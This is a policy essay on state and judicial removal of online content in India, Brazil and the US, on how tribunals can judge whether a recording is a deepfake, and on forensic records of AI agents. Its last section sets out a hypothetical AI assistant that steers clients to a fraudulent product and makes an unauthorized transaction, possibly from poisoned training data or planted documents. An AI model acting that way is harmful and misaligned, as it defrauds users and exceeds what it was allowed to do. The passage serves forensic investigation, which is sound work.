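India's Information Technology Act gives the government two ways to get material removed. Section 69A lets it block content on listed grounds such as public order, but it must give written reasons, try to notify the people affected, and submit to review by a committee. In Shreya Singhal (2015), the Supreme Court upheld this power largely because of those safeguards. Section 79 normally protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but under section 79(3)(b) a platform loses that protection if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. Officials now use these notices as a separate removal power, without section 69A's safeguards.

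Many of the notices go through Sahyog, a portal the home ministry opened in October 2024 for central ministries, state governments and police forces. It followed a Delhi High Court order about platforms' slow responses to such requests, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, a critical account by a digital rights group. The officials who want a post removed also decide whether it is unlawful. The Wire obtained the portal's manual for platforms and reports that it leaves journalists and creators out of its definition of "stakeholders" and sets out no independent review before a removal. According to Tech Policy Press, the authorities often withhold blocking orders even from affected people who ask for them.

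The grounds are also very broad. The government's lawyer assured the Karnataka High Court that the notices concerned only unlawful material, but according to SFLC.in, his examples included "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state." An accurate report about a collapsed bridge could show the nation in a poor state. In February 2026, The Wire lost its Instagram account for about two hours after the government objected to a 52-second satirical cartoon.

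Rules about who may send a notice do not help if nobody enforces them. Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, received two notices about his posts on X, one of which showed pilgrims blocking a highway. He told Singh, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that police inspectors had sent both and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them. Since November 2025, the rules have required police notices to come from a specially authorized officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher, several ranks above an inspector. If Gupta is right, the notices broke that rule and X forwarded them to him anyway.

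Nobody has published a full count of removals. The available figures overlap and measure different things:

- India's IT ministry issued 24,300 direct orders in 2025, and state police sent 2,312 more through Sahyog in its first year, according to Tech Policy Press.
- X received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 91% of them, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*.
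- Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, as Singh reports. It can now do this automatically and in bulk, according to The Wire.

Court documents in X's lawsuit provide the best evidence on how many notices were political. *Indian Govt. Censored Criticism of Union Ministers, Claims X* (Newsreel Asia, 2025), which summarizes an analysis by The Hindu, reports that about a third of 66 notices targeted material critical of ministers and government agencies. The other two-thirds may have been routine. A portal that carries many legitimate requests is also a convenient way to send political ones, because platforms get used to complying.

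### X Corp v Union of India

X argued that officials can order blocking only under section 69A. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected this argument on September 24, 2025, and called the Sahyog portal "an instrument of public good," The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* reports. He held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules, and that an American company cannot claim the free speech rights that India's constitution gives to citizens.

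The judge's treatment of Shreya Singhal is weak because, as X says in its appeal, sections 69A and 79 have not changed since that ruling. His point about citizenship is stronger, but Indian publishers do have those rights. He dismissed an application to intervene by DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers. He therefore never fully tested the notices against the rights of the people whose posts they remove.

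X's appeal has made little progress. In March 2026 the High Court asked the government to respond, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026), and scheduled a hearing for June 11, according to The Quint. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over X's appeal, DigiPub's appeal and two Bombay cases, one of them brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra. On July 22 the Supreme Court stayed all four. *Union of India v. Digipub News India Foundation* (2026), the Supreme Court of India's record of that hearing, lists lawyers for the government but none for the other side. The Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely in September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. No ruling on X's appeal could be found as of early December 2026, more than 14 months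 after the judgment.

The government says a single national ruling would prevent High Courts from contradicting one another, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*. That is a reasonable aim, but officials can keep sending takedown notices with a three-hour deadline while the main challenges to those notices are stayed.

X is under pressure to join the Sahyog portal. In August it asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October, in a case about child sexual abuse material, India's Supreme Court wrote that it expected "much more" from Sahyog than the portal could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The court's order, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs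 S. Harish* (2026), also discusses notice and ways to object. Such material is the best use for a fast removal system, since no political viewpoint is at stake. But once every platform has joined for that purpose, officials can send political notices through the same portal.

### Falsity, insult or dignity?

Indian politicians also go to judges, who at least have to give reasons. The table compares four interim orders from 2026.

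| Applicant | Court and date | Material | Main ground | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghav Chadha, member of parliament | Delhi, July 1 | AI images and other posts about his change of party | Defamation, judged item by item | Six items removed, the rest left up |
| Saleem Shervani, former minister | Delhi, August 4 | Two AI videos linking him to a gangster | Falsity, as he alleged it | Removal within 36 hours and a ban on republishing |
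| Nitin Gadkari, transport minister | Bombay, August 5 | AI videos and posts alleging illegal profits from an ethanol policy | Falsity and insult | Immediate removal |
| Rekha Gupta, chief minister of Delhi | Delhi, November 6 | An opposition party's AI satire showing her selling liquor | Dignity | Immediate removal of posts at six addresses |

Shervani had the most straightforward case. The videos showed him asking the gangster to break a strike by force. Prokerala's *Delhi HC directs takedown of AI-generated videos targeting former Union Minister Shervani* (2026) reports that he told the court none of the events had happened and that Meta had left the videos up after he sent legal notices. If so, a rapid body should have ordered their removal, ideally in well under the three weeks it took. But the article quotes the judge only as saying that removal "appears appropriate", which gives the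 person who posted the videos little to challenge.

In Gadkari's case, Justice Arif Doctor found the claims about ethanol profits defamatory on a first view, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). That finding would have been enough to justify removing forged videos. He also called the material "absolutely vile and abusive" and said it had no place on a platform open to young people, according to The Pioneer's *'Such Material Has No Place'* (2026). Insult is a much broader ground for removal than falsity, because a true accusation can be abusive.

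Doctor added that Gadkari could report similar posts directly to the platforms in future and that they should act promptly. This helps someone who faces constant reposts, but it also lets a minister make the first decision about which new accusations are unlawful. Gadkari's petition referred to claims that his son runs an agricultural company. A platform's reviewer may struggle to tell a forged video about ethanol profits from a fair question about a family business.

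Gupta's order relied mainly on dignity. The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), Delhi's main opposition party, had shown her as a liquor vendor and delivery agent for an invented scheme called "Ghar Ghar Theka", roughly "a liquor shop in every home." Justice Manoj Jain thought the visuals were a "near-perfect imitation" that could make people believe she really sold liquor, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta*. His argument there is about falsity, but few voters would believe that the head of their government delivers liquor.

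His main argument, as Jha reports in *Delhi High Court orders removal of AAP's AI-generated posts*, was that an "offensive portrayal" that hurt the chief minister's dignity could not be permissible satire. One clip showed her serving drinks to men at night to romantic music, which a judge could reasonably see as a sexist insult. But satire of politicians usually attacks their dignity, so this reasoning would prohibit much of it. In Colorado, a video showed Senator Kipp as a grocery cashier, and a hearing officer treated it as protected parody.

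Jain also ruled without hearing AAP, even though the posts came from the party's official accounts and the court could have contacted it that day. He set the next hearing for December 4, four weeks later. That delay might have been harmless outside a campaign, but during one it would have settled the dispute before the next hearing.

Chadha's case shows a more careful approach. After he left AAP for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), people posted pictures showing him in a sari while Prime Minister Narendra Modi showered him with money. Justice Subramonium Prasad compared such criticism to newspaper cartoons and refused a blanket order, as Jha reports in *Raghav Chadha personality rights*. The ruling came nearly six weeks after a hearing in May, a delay that would have been too long just before a vote.

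A politician's rank can also influence a case whose merits do not depend on it. In September, Justice Girish Kathpalia ordered Meta to remove explicit images that combined a woman's face with a picture of Prime Minister Modi. She had received death threats, and the order was plainly justified. But according to Rediff's *Matter of country's PM* (2026), the judge called the situation extraordinary because it concerned the prime minister as well as her. She would have deserved an equally fast order if the man in the picture had held no office.

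The reported cases show that an officeholder can win a fast order on grounds that have little to do with deception. Gadkari, Gupta and Chadha all belong to the BJP, but a handful of cases is too few to tell whether Indian judges favor the party.

### The dispute over Brazil's judges

In Brazil, critics worry mainly about how much power a single judge can hold. On October 20, 2022, ten days before the runoff between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the electoral court let its president, Alexandre de Moraes, extend removal orders to identical posts without a new complaint. It also voted 4 to 3 to make a company wait until after the runoff to release a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro.

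Moraes also sat on the Supreme Court, where he led an investigation that the court itself had opened in 2019 into online attacks against it. In 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published messages in which his aides informally asked the electoral court's disinformation unit for reports to use in the investigation. Moraes said the procedures were official and proper. His critics objected that he was choosing targets, gathering evidence and ruling on it himself.

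Defenders reply that Brazil's elections were under real attack. On the day of the 2022 runoff, highway police stopped buses carrying voters, especially in the northeast, where Lula was strongest. Moraes summoned the police director and had the operations halted that day. The following January, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court, and in 2025 the court convicted him of plotting a coup. Moraes also ruled against Lula's campaign, for example ordering it to take down a video linking Bolsonaro to pedophilia.

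The defenders are right that someone has to be able to rule on election day. But stopping a police operation that keeps people from voting protects the vote whatever the voters think. That is very different from withholding a documentary from voters on the theory that it might mislead them.

By 2026 the electoral court could also be suspected of favoring Bolsonaro's side, because he had appointed its new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, to the Supreme Court. But the court's rulings that year favored each side at times. It ordered the removal of posts tying each candidate to a drug gang, which is about as fair a comparison as a campaign provides. Lula lost several ads, but his coalition's complaint also led to the fine against Meta, and Nunes Marques himself suspended posts attacking Lula.

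The court's opposite rulings on the two synthetic depictions of Jair Bolsonaro are harder to reconcile. One innocent explanation is that the real Bolsonaro did support his son, so only the video backing Lula falsely attributed an endorsement to him. But the majority relied on the convention exception instead, which made the result look more arbitrary than necessary.

To measure whether the court was biased, researchers would need all the complaints, including the ones it refused, and would have to compare similar complaints from each side. The newspaper's count of 41 removals does not allow this comparison. Equal numbers of orders against each side would not prove that the court was neutral, because a campaign that breaks the rules twice as often should have twice as many orders against it.

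### Selective enforcement in the United States

Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal deadline, and the danger is that it will choose its targets politically. A politically loyal agency could pursue platforms that host the president's critics and ignore the same failures elsewhere. The threat of a case could be enough to make those platforms remove whatever the president's allies complained about.

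President Trump added to these fears in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the TAKE IT DOWN bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Two weeks later he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had criticized X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for protected speech. The demand did not involve the Act, but it is good evidence that the fear is reasonable.

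The FTC's record under the Act shows no clear sign of favoritism so far. The companies it wrote to before the deadline included X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's biggest donors, and the nudification sites it warned first had no obvious politics. But these letters are weak evidence of impartiality, because a letter does little harm to a political ally. The first penalty against a large platform will be a much better test, especially if the FTC publishes how many complaints it has received about that platform's competitors.

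### Testing the safeguards

Mixed appointments work only if the government cannot undo them. American law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to come from one party, but the president dismissed the members from the other party anyway. Brazil's electoral judges come from several institutions and serve short terms, which makes the whole court harder to capture, but the court still gave its own president more power in the last days of a campaign. In India, a better way of appointing judges would not help against notices that never reach a judge.

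Random assignment keeps a politician from choosing a friendly judge, as long as he cannot try again. If one judge in five is biased in his favor, a single complaint has a 20% chance of reaching that judge. If he splits it into five complaints that are assigned independently, the chance that at least one reaches that judge rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Related complaints should therefore go to the same judge. Random assignment also makes the outcome depend heavily on which judge is drawn, as Prasad and Jain's different approaches to satire suggest.

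Panels make the outcome depend less on who happens to hear the case. If each member has a one-in-five chance of being biased, and their biases are independent, the chance that at least two of three are biased is about 10%. The biases probably aren't independent if the same politician appointed all three. A panel does not have to delay the first order, because a single judge can issue one lasting 24 hours while two colleagues prepare to join the hearing on whether to extend it.

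Publishing orders would make the biggest immediate difference in India. A Brazilian newspaper could count removals because the electoral court posts its decisions, while the public in India learned about the 66 notices to X through a lawsuit. Publication also lets outsiders compare how a body treats the government and the opposition. Published orders should leave out the names of people in sexual images and any links to the images.

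Officeholders who complain should face stricter rules, since they can answer critics in front of a large audience and have the most to gain from silencing them. American libel law already requires public officials to prove that a speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A rapid body could seldom establish within a day what a speaker knew, but it could require an officeholder to show that the material makes a false factual claim that viewers would probably believe. It could also refuse to act on complaints based only on insult or dignity.

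Under that test, Shervani would still win if the scenes were invented, and Gadkari would win against forged videos but not against posts that were only rude. Gupta would probably lose, or at most get a label. The body should also notify a known opponent before it rules, which would have given AAP a chance to defend its posts. Sexual deepfakes need an exception, because women in elected office still have a claim to privacy.

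Automatic court review is the most valuable of these safeguards because it makes delay hurt the government instead of the speaker. Suppose every notice under section 79(3)(b) expired after 72 hours unless a judge gave the speaker a chance to respond and then extended it. The government would have to defend its notices continually and would gain much less from freezing the lawsuits against them. Sexual images and child abuse material could stay offline during the review.

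Eight judges working seven-hour days could review all 29,118 requests to X, though a government might object that there are too many notices for judges to read. The requests come to about 161 a day, and the estimate assumes 20 minutes for each, which is a guess. Requests to other platforms and requests that cover hundreds of posts would add to the work, but review by judges would also give officials a reason to send fewer.

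## Can a tribunal tell within hours whether a recording is fake?

Saleem Shervani's case in Delhi depended on whether the scenes in two videos had ever happened. A judge who had to decide that in one evening might have only Shervani's word as evidence. Better evidence tends to arrive later, roughly in this order: the original file, provenance data or a watermark, a score from an automated detector, and finally a human expert's opinion.

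### The sworn denial

In January 2024 a recording spread around Baltimore County, Maryland, in which a high school principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. His union said it was fake. The school district put him on leave anyway, and he received threats. In late April, more than three months later, the police announced that the recording was made with AI and arrested the school's athletic director, who later accepted a conviction without admitting guilt.

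A rapid body could have had the principal's denial within an hour. American federal courts accept a signed statement under penalty of perjury, so he would not have needed a notary. The details make such a statement useful. If he says where he was that day and who else would have been in the room, a clerk can check some of it by telephone.

A general denial is weaker evidence, because people who really said something embarrassing deny it too. Suppose everyone misrepresented by a deepfake denies saying the words, and so do half of the people in genuine recordings. A denial then only doubles the odds that the clip is fake, which would raise a judge's initial estimate of 30% to about 46%.

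A judge can often avoid deciding whether a nude image is fake, because the case depends on whether the woman shown consented to its publication, and she can swear that she did not.

### The original file and its source

The judge can next order the person who posted the recording to hand over the original file. A copy downloaded from a social network has usually lost metadata such as the date and device, and the platform has compressed it again. With the original, an examiner can compare timestamps, look for traces of editing software and check whether the file's structure matches what the supposed phone or camera normally produces. This can take less than an hour if the poster cooperates.

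Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts evidence rules for the US federal judiciary, has proposed eight kinds of facts that could support a claim that a recording is fake. They include missing metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person can see or hear in the recording. One of the others is that the party offering the recording is known to use generative AI tools, as a large part of the population now does.

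Detectives in Maryland got a crucial lead by tracing the email account that first sent the recording, but they needed records from outside companies, which rarely arrive the same day. Searching for the footage the forger started from is quicker. Many fake videos change the mouth and voice in a real interview, so an older video with the same clothes and background can expose them within minutes. This doesn't help with a cloned voice or a scene that a model generated from scratch.

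Metadata is easy to edit, and a trusted source can lie. In a federal case in Texas that Brinsa describes, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the case, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication. Nobody has established whether AI was involved.

An honest poster may also withhold the file to protect a confidential source. A judge could let an independent examiner inspect the file in private and report only the result.

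Even with a complete file, a judge needs to ask whether the recording misrepresents what happened, which is a narrower question than whether AI altered it. After a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner on April 25, 2026, a Facebook account posted an AI-enhanced copy of authentic security footage. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that fact-checkers confirmed this on April 27 and 29. A detector that flagged the clip would have been correct, but the shooting was real.

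### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and consumers see it as "Content Credentials." A camera or editing program computes a cryptographic hash of the content, adds a record of what it did, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature in seconds. If someone has changed the content since it was signed, the hash no longer matches.

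A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. The signing can also go wrong, as it did in 2025 when a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

Far more often, the data is lost, because screenshots don't preserve it and many platforms strip it from uploads. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it wasn't real.

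Watermarks partly solve this problem because they are in the pixels or the sound. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes that people don't notice but matching software can find, often even after ordinary compression. A positive result is strong evidence that a particular company's AI made or edited the item. But running a picture through another image generator can erase the mark, and someone could discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial edit with an AI tool that adds a watermark. A tribunal would also need access to many detectors. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the federal judiciary's evidence committee in October 2026 that each company runs its own system and that there is no universal check.

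A judge can infer almost nothing from a clip's lack of provenance data or a watermark. Suppose 10% of the genuine recordings that reach the tribunal have valid provenance data and none of the fakes do. If a clip had a 30% chance of being fake before the check, finding no provenance data raises that chance to only about 32%. A missing watermark is similarly weak evidence that a clip is genuine, because a forger can choose a model that doesn't add one. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that labeling schemes could even make people trust unmarked fakes more.

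Adoption is growing, but most phones in use still do not sign what they record. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign their photos by default, and Google said in November 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items with SynthID.

Several governments now require AI-generated content to be marked. China has required AI services to put labels in file metadata since September 2025, and India's February 2026 rules require embedded identifiers where technically feasible. The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form since August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. A code of practice is meant to fill in the details. California's AI Transparency Act set an August 2026 start date for large AI providers, and large platforms there must begin disclosing provenance data in January 2027. These rules should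 help tribunals find marks in more AI-generated recordings. They will do less to make a missing mark useful as evidence that a recording is real, because people can run openly available models on their own computers and leave the marks out.

### How accurate are the detectors?

An automated detector is usually a neural network trained on labeled examples of real and fake media. It returns a score in seconds or minutes, and the user treats anything above a threshold as fake.

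Lin and colleagues ran the test closest to a tribunal's work. They collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly about American politics, and that outside fact-checkers or news organizations had verified. Some were genuine items that people had wrongly called deepfakes. In September 2025 they tested commercial detectors and general-purpose chatbots on this collection. The most accurate image tool, Reality Defender, was right 94% of the time. It missed 11 of 199 fakes and flagged 4 of 32 genuine images as fake.

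Video was much harder. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Video tool | Fakes missed, of 141 | Genuine videos flagged, of 32 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 24 (17%) | 19 (59%) | 75% |
| Hive Moderation | 93 (66%) | 3 (9%) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 52 (37%) | 2 (6%) | 69% |
| Calling every video fake | 0 | 32 (100%) | 82% |

None of the three commercial video tools or four paid chatbots was as accurate as calling every video fake. Most of the videos were fake, so this result reflects the limits of accuracy as a measure more than the quality of the tools. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem when it tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. Commercial services typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models and then open-source detectors, but always answering "fake"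 would have scored 79%. A judge should therefore ask a vendor for both the share of fakes its tool misses and the share of genuine clips it flags. Several companies in the test by Lin and colleagues advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the tools tested scored below 65%.

GPT-5's result on genuine videos is encouraging but may overstate its ability. Lin and colleagues note that paid chatbots can search the web, and fact-checkers had already written about the material in this collection. Nobody will have written about a clip that appeared two hours ago. The models tested are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

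Research detectors have done worse on material in circulation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Their benchmark includes fakes made with 26 generation methods and clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, where stickers, subtitles and filters cover part of the picture. An older benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, showed a similar gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that open-source models originally scored between 61% and 69% on it, and the best commercial tool 82%. They raised one of the open-source models to 81% by tuning it better, so poor setup caused some of the early failure.

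The first of the three weaknesses that matter most to a tribunal is compression, which smooths away the faint traces that detectors look for. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, generated more than 500,000 fake images and found that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce detectors' performance. *LITE* (2026) cites a similar drop after social-media compression. But when Lin and colleagues compressed items that had already circulated, the scores barely changed, probably because the platforms' own compression had already removed the traces. This is another reason to get the original file before running a detector.

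Fakes from unfamiliar generators are harder to detect because each family of models leaves different traces, and a detector may recognize only those in its training data. A forger using last month's model has an advantage over a detector built last year. Detectors are also less reliable on unfamiliar speakers and languages. A voice detector trained mostly on English may mistake the sounds of a less familiar language for signs of synthesis, or miss real signs. A tribunal in a small country should therefore test its tools on local recordings before an election.

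### When most disputed recordings are genuine

Suppose a detector correctly identifies 90% of fake clips and 90% of genuine ones, and a tribunal runs it on 1,000 disputed clips. If 300 are fake, it flags 270 of them, along with 70 of the 700 genuine clips. About one in five of the 340 flagged clips is therefore genuine. That share depends heavily on what proportion of the disputed clips are fake.

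| Fakes among 1,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A judge who hears that it is "90% accurate" and assumes each flag is 90% likely to be correct would be right only in the first row.

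The results can be much worse with the error rates from the video test. If 300 of the 1,000 clips are fake, AI or Not would flag about 665, and more than 60% of those would be genuine. GPT-5 would flag about 233, of which 19% would be genuine. But the 19% figure is based on GPT-5 wrongly flagging two of 32 genuine videos. With so small a sample, the true rate at which it flags genuine videos could plausibly be as high as 21%, and about 43% of its flags would then be wrong.

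A tribunal would do better to treat a flag as a reason to call the poster and an expert immediately than as enough for removal, even when the formula would justify a short order. In the earlier example, removal was justified if the chance that a video was unlawful exceeded 29%. A flagged clip in the third row of the table has a 50% chance of being fake, so if every fake were unlawful, the formula would favor taking it down. But removing every such clip would take down, on average, one genuine recording for every fake, which few people would accept from a court during an election.

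Nobody knows the real share of fakes among disputed recordings, and it would change with the rules. If a complaint and a detector's flag were enough to get a recording removed, more politicians would complain about genuine recordings, and a flag would become less reliable evidence of a fake. A rapid tribunal could estimate the share from the cases it has resolved. It should make separate estimates for election clips and sexual images, since people have different reasons to complain about each.

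Running three detectors helps less than it seems to. If they were trained on similar data, they will often make the same mistake, so their agreement is little better evidence than one detector's result.

### Experts on call

A human examiner can compare a voice with known recordings, check whether the shadows and echoes fit the room, and recognize when a detector is unreliable for the recording at hand. Looking or listening alone is no longer enough. Brinsa reports that Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the evidence committee that people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from real media. At the same meeting, Anderson of OpenAI doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Both work on labeling systems for AI media, so they have some interest in courts relying on labels, but the benchmarks give their claims a fair amount of support.

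The best model for emergency help is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. It connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with specialists who analyze a suspicious file and explain the result. WITNESS found that even some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it studied, for reasons such as heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. These cases are probably harder than average, since people send the Force the files they can't settle themselves, but a tribunal's cases would be hard for the same reason.

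Fakes are also getting harder to detect. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, which draws on the Force's cases, warns that realistic longer videos and forgeries made with several tools in sequence are outpacing detection. For Brazil's October 2026 election, WITNESS set up the first regional version of the Force with local fact-checkers and forensic experts, according to its *News and Events*. Their knowledge of Portuguese and of how candidates normally sound should help.

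As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public figures for the Force's total number of cases or average turnaround. Individual cases suggest that experts often need longer than a duty judge has. The fact-checks of the security footage took two and four days, and examining the Maryland recording took months. A rapid body would need examiners under contract, with someone on duty throughout the weekend before a vote. It should also let them answer "cannot tell," because an expert who has to choose between real and fake in three hours will sometimes guess.

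### When a true recording is called fake

People who know that deepfakes exist can also dismiss genuine recordings, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. In April 2023 a political opponent released two audio clips in which the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister called the clips fabricated. The news site Rest of World had them tested through the Rapid Response Force, a case listed in WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. The analysts could not agree on the first clip but judged the second authentic. Their findings appeared in July, more than two months after the clips were released.

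A tribunal that ordered such a clip removed in the meantime would have hidden a genuine recording and given the minister's denial official support. If the tribunal instead leaves a clip up because the complainant couldn't prove it was fake, the other side will advertise the ruling as proof that the clip is genuine. The order should state whether the tribunal found the clip genuine or found only that the complainant hadn't proved it fake.

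Requiring people to deny a recording under oath can help a tribunal judge whether it is fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about its driver-assistance system, and argued that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found that troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. A politician may readily tell reporters that a recording is "AI" but be much less willing to swear to it, so a rapid tribunal should refuse to start a case without a signed and specific denial.

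In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council gave judges similar advice in nonbinding guidance. According to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the council advised them neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. The council cited *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

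### Who has to prove it?

If the evidence is still inconclusive at the deadline, the burden of proof decides the case. Brazil's electoral judges can put that burden on the party that published a recording. If a campaign that made its own video refuses to hand over the project files, the judge can reasonably hold that against it. The judge can infer very little from the silence of someone who only reposted the clip, because that person never had the original.

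The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes evidence rules for the US federal courts, has drafted a more balanced version. Rule 901 currently requires a party offering a recording to present only enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine, and testimony from a witness who knows about the recording is usually enough. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls a recording an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, and a witness's word would no longer ordinarily be enough.

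The draft would not directly govern most takedown cases. It covers recordings that a party offers as genuine, whereas the target of a deepfake shows the judge the clip to prove it is fake. American judges can also consider evidence at an interim hearing that they would exclude at trial. A rapid tribunal could still borrow the draft's two steps. The complainant would supply a specific sworn denial and one independent reason to believe it, such as a witness or the footage the forger used. The poster would then have a few hours to produce the file or explain where it came from. A newspaper protecting a source could meet that burden through a confidential examination or by describing how it verified the recording.

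A second draft, Rule 707, covers AI output that serves as expert evidence, which would include a detector's score. Anyone offering such output at trial without an expert would have to show that it came from a reliable method, reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to show this. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case and whether independent evaluators can get access to it. By that standard, a score from a tool that has passed only laboratory tests should carry little weight when the recording is a compressed clip in Tamil.

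Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee declined to move either forward and decided to consult technology experts first. It thought a deepfake rule unnecessary for now but wanted one ready in case that changed. Of the 931 federal judges who replied to a survey, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that an unsupported objection fails in most federal courtrooms. But the 15 can't include cases where nobody noticed the fake, and the judges who didn't reply may have had different experiences.

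The committee heard from its experts on October 15. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The delay is defensible for ordinary trials, where lawyers have months to hire an examiner, but a legislature that creates a rapid tribunal would have to write separate evidence rules for it.

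## What evidence shows what an AI system did?

Testimony can help in some cases, such as when a politician swears that she never said the words in a recording. But if an AI agent acted with nobody watching, an investigator has to work from records: the prompts the agent received, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called, its outputs, its permissions, and the model's version and settings. Companies that may be liable for the harm hold most of these records, and some last less than a second.

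A rapid body can act before it has all the evidence. To order that an agent be stopped, the body needs to know roughly what the agent did, who runs it and whether it is still active. Investigators can determine later why the agent behaved as it did, as long as somebody keeps the evidence.

### Who holds the records

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators can collect the shortest-lived items first. The table broadly follows that ranking and adds permissions and settings.

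| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's working memory | Whoever runs the chips | Often gone by the next request |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions and retrieved documents | The business using the model, sometimes the provider | Gone after the request unless someone logs it |
| Tool calls in transit | The business and the outside service | Gone unless someone captures them |
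| Logs of requests, outputs and tool calls | The business, the provider or both | Until someone deletes them, if logging was on |
| The document store the agent searches | The business | Changes with every edit |
| Permissions and settings | The business and the provider | Until the next change, unless someone keeps old versions |
| The model version | The provider | Stable, but the provider may replace or retire it |
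| Training data | The developer | The most stable |

The most fragile evidence is lost unless somebody set up logging before the incident. The developer keeps the most durable evidence, which often explains the cause best. The person harmed usually has neither kind. For example, if an agent enters someone's server, the owner can see the commands that arrived but not the prompt that led to them.

### What each level of access can support

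Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented case through three investigations. A financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorized transaction. Someone may have poisoned the training data or planted text in the firm's documents, or the model's provider may have updated it badly.

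The model's provider has full (white-box) access, so it can compare the model with an earlier version and trace the behavior to particular training examples. In the scenario, the provider finds poisoned examples and reports the cause with high confidence.

The firm has grey-box access, meaning it can see only the logs and its own settings. It can match up prompts, documents and tool calls, and show that its payment checks ran as configured. It can also show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behavior. This evidence supports a medium-confidence conclusion.

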